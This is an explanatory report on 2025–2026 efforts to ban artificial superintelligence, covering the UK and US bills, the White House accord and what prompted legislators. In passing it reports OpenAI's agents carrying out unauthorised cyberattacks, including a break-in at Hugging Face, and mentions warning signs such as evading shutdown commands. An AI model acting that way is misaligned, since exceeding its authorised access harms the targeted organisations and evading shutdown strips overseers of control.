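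The government responded cautiously. A minister told Parliament on 3 December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the AI Security Institute was gathering evidence on the risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

By May 2026, ControlAI had then drafted a bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and expected its supporters to introduce it soon (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September.

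The bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses to the state. It would cover any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the same definition from the bill in Parliament. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, gives the details:

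| Activity | What the draft would do |
|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, on purpose or recklessly | Up to life in prison; for companies, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating it | The same penalties |
| Automating AI research to a substantial extent | The same penalties |
| Training that improves certain dangerous skills, such as hacking or manipulation | Ministers must prescribe precautions; ignoring them is an offence |
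| Supplying large amounts of computing power | Providers designated by ministers must record who uses it and why |
| International policy | The government must make progress towards a worldwide ban |

Courts would also have to order the destruction of models and equipment involved in the most serious offences.

ControlAI says it wants only to prohibit superintelligence, but this draft would affect a good deal of ordinary frontier development. If a company's work made a model materially better at hacking, a court would presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or acted unreasonably. But general improvements in programming often make models better at hacking too, so a cautious company might stop training more capable models in Britain, in which case the law would work much like a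 national halt.

The rule on automated research has a gap. It covers only AI that sets the direction of research without a person's approval at each important stage, so companies might legally continue automating research by having someone sign off on each stage.

Few of the leading companies' largest training runs are likely to take place in Britain, so the clause on international policy may matter most, but it depends on a government that doesn't want the bill. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers wouldn't support the bill but were considering narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to reconsider, and the government repeated that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

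Private members' bills, which backbench legislators introduce without government support, rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first chance of a full debate, and described much further progress as unlikely. On 18 November, Davies (2026) announced a debate led by a Welsh MP in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. If that was the first Commons debate on the subject, MPs had probably not debated Sobel's bill on the 13th.

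In June Sobel proposed an amendment on an emergency "kill switch" for AI, an idea closer to MIRI's off switch. ControlAI published the amendment in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and Mondaq reports that the government rejected this idea too.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

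The pause would apply above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the same threshold as PauseAI's proposal. The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements. The bill falls short of a halt, though, because a new department could end the pause by finishing its rules.

HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) reports that under the proposed bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve a company and seize its assets. Employees who broke the law without making the decisions could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years.

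According to HK01, the ban would also cover systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in July. The new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, according to the sponsors' summary from Senator Sanders's office. Depending on how officials read the text, some existing models might need changes before anyone could legally use them.

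Both versions of the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee after the midterms, according to Landes. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House version, wants Democrats to make it a priority on the first day of the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump can veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each.

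The bill's support among Republican voters may not last once more of them hear who is behind it. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) presented the bill as a socialist import and quoted a claim that ControlAI had drafted it in London. Its evidence was a TIME report that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one", which doesn't show that ControlAI drafted the U.S. bill. In a poll, 63 per cent of Republicans liked the proposal, but the poll was taken before most of this criticism, and party loyalty could change their view quickly.

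### The White House accord

Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no limit on training and nobody can enforce it in court.

Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that he had told the United Nations a week earlier that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". He opposes slowing down mainly because he thinks China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. This puts limited pressure on him because he can't run for president again, but it may worry Republicans who want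 to succeed him.

The accord could still help advocates if auditors get real access to the companies, because any later law would need people who know how to inspect the companies. But it could also give Congress an excuse to delay legislation.

### What changed in 2026?

The politics of superintelligence changed much faster than public opinion about it. In 2023, 63 per cent of American voters already wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, and in 2026, 58 per cent opposed building it. The questions differ too much to show a small change in opinion, but the results don't suggest a large one. The main candidates for explaining why legislators introduced bills in 2026 and not in 2023 are therefore years of campaigning, the summer's incidents and warnings from people inside AI companies.

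| Date | Campaigns and governments | Incidents and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 100 British legislators back ControlAI | |
| May–June 2026 | ControlAI has a draft bill; Sobel proposes a kill switch | |
| July | Burnham becomes prime minister | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; company employees call for tools to pace AI |
| Early September | Sanders and Casar announce their bill; Sobel introduces his | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
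| Mid-September | Over 70 British legislators call for a ban | Amodei, Altman and Musk call for pacing |
| Late September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill; Trump signs the accord | |
| 30 November | Burnham proposes an international compact | The AI Security Institute warns him about loss of control |

Campaigning best explains the British bill's contents, since ControlAI had written a draft two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Without it, Sobel would probably have had no detailed ban to introduce in September. ControlAI had also recruited supporters well before the summer. In July Sobel counted more than 125 parliamentarians in its coalition, only about 25 more than in December, so recruitment doesn't seem to have accelerated much before the incidents became widely known.

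The incidents probably explain much of the attention. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the two bills to growing fears about systems escaping human control. Sobel wrote of "an early warning shot" and said there might not be many more. But he had warned about AI and cyberattacks in June, so the break-in gave him a better example of something he already believed.

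Coxon's resignation came too late to explain either bill. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on about 8 September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Sanders and Casar had announced their bill the week before, and Sobel introduced his on about the same day. Miotti credits the warning with waking up lawmakers around the world. It may have helped prompt the letter British legislators published three days after the resignation, and the public estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent.

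Politicians mostly cite experts and insiders when they explain their positions. Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn Congress before it acted, and Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, according to Common Dreams. Sherman cited a book. These explanations are only partly reliable, because a politician has more reason to quote a Nobel laureate than to mention the campaign group that helped with the text.

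Burnham gave the fullest account, telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the AI Security Institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A recent attack had forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline. Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI, but investigators hadn't established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

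Burnham's response went further than anything the British government had offered a year earlier. He set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and benefits for the public. It doesn't propose to stop or ban anything. The campaign for a ban may have made this milder plan easier to adopt, but Burnham might have done the same anyway after hearing from his own experts.

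The experts' influence is partly a result of earlier advocacy, so campaigners deserve some of the credit for the change. People who worked quietly inside institutions helped bring about Britain's AI Security Institute in 2023, and Burnham quoted the institute's letter three years later.

Comparing countries could help separate the causes, because news of the Hugging Face break-in reached all of them while ControlAI worked in only a few. ControlAI had briefed legislators in both countries where these bills appeared, Britain and the United States. That suggests campaigning affected what politicians asked for, but ControlAI presumably chose those countries because they mattered most for AI and seemed likely to listen. Both also had new political reasons to act, since Britain had a new prime minister and the United States had elections approaching.

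This record doesn't show how much of the change would have happened without the campaigns, or whether the campaigns would have achieved anything without the incidents. Both were probably necessary, since legislators who wanted to respond in September could use a bill that campaigners had finished in May.
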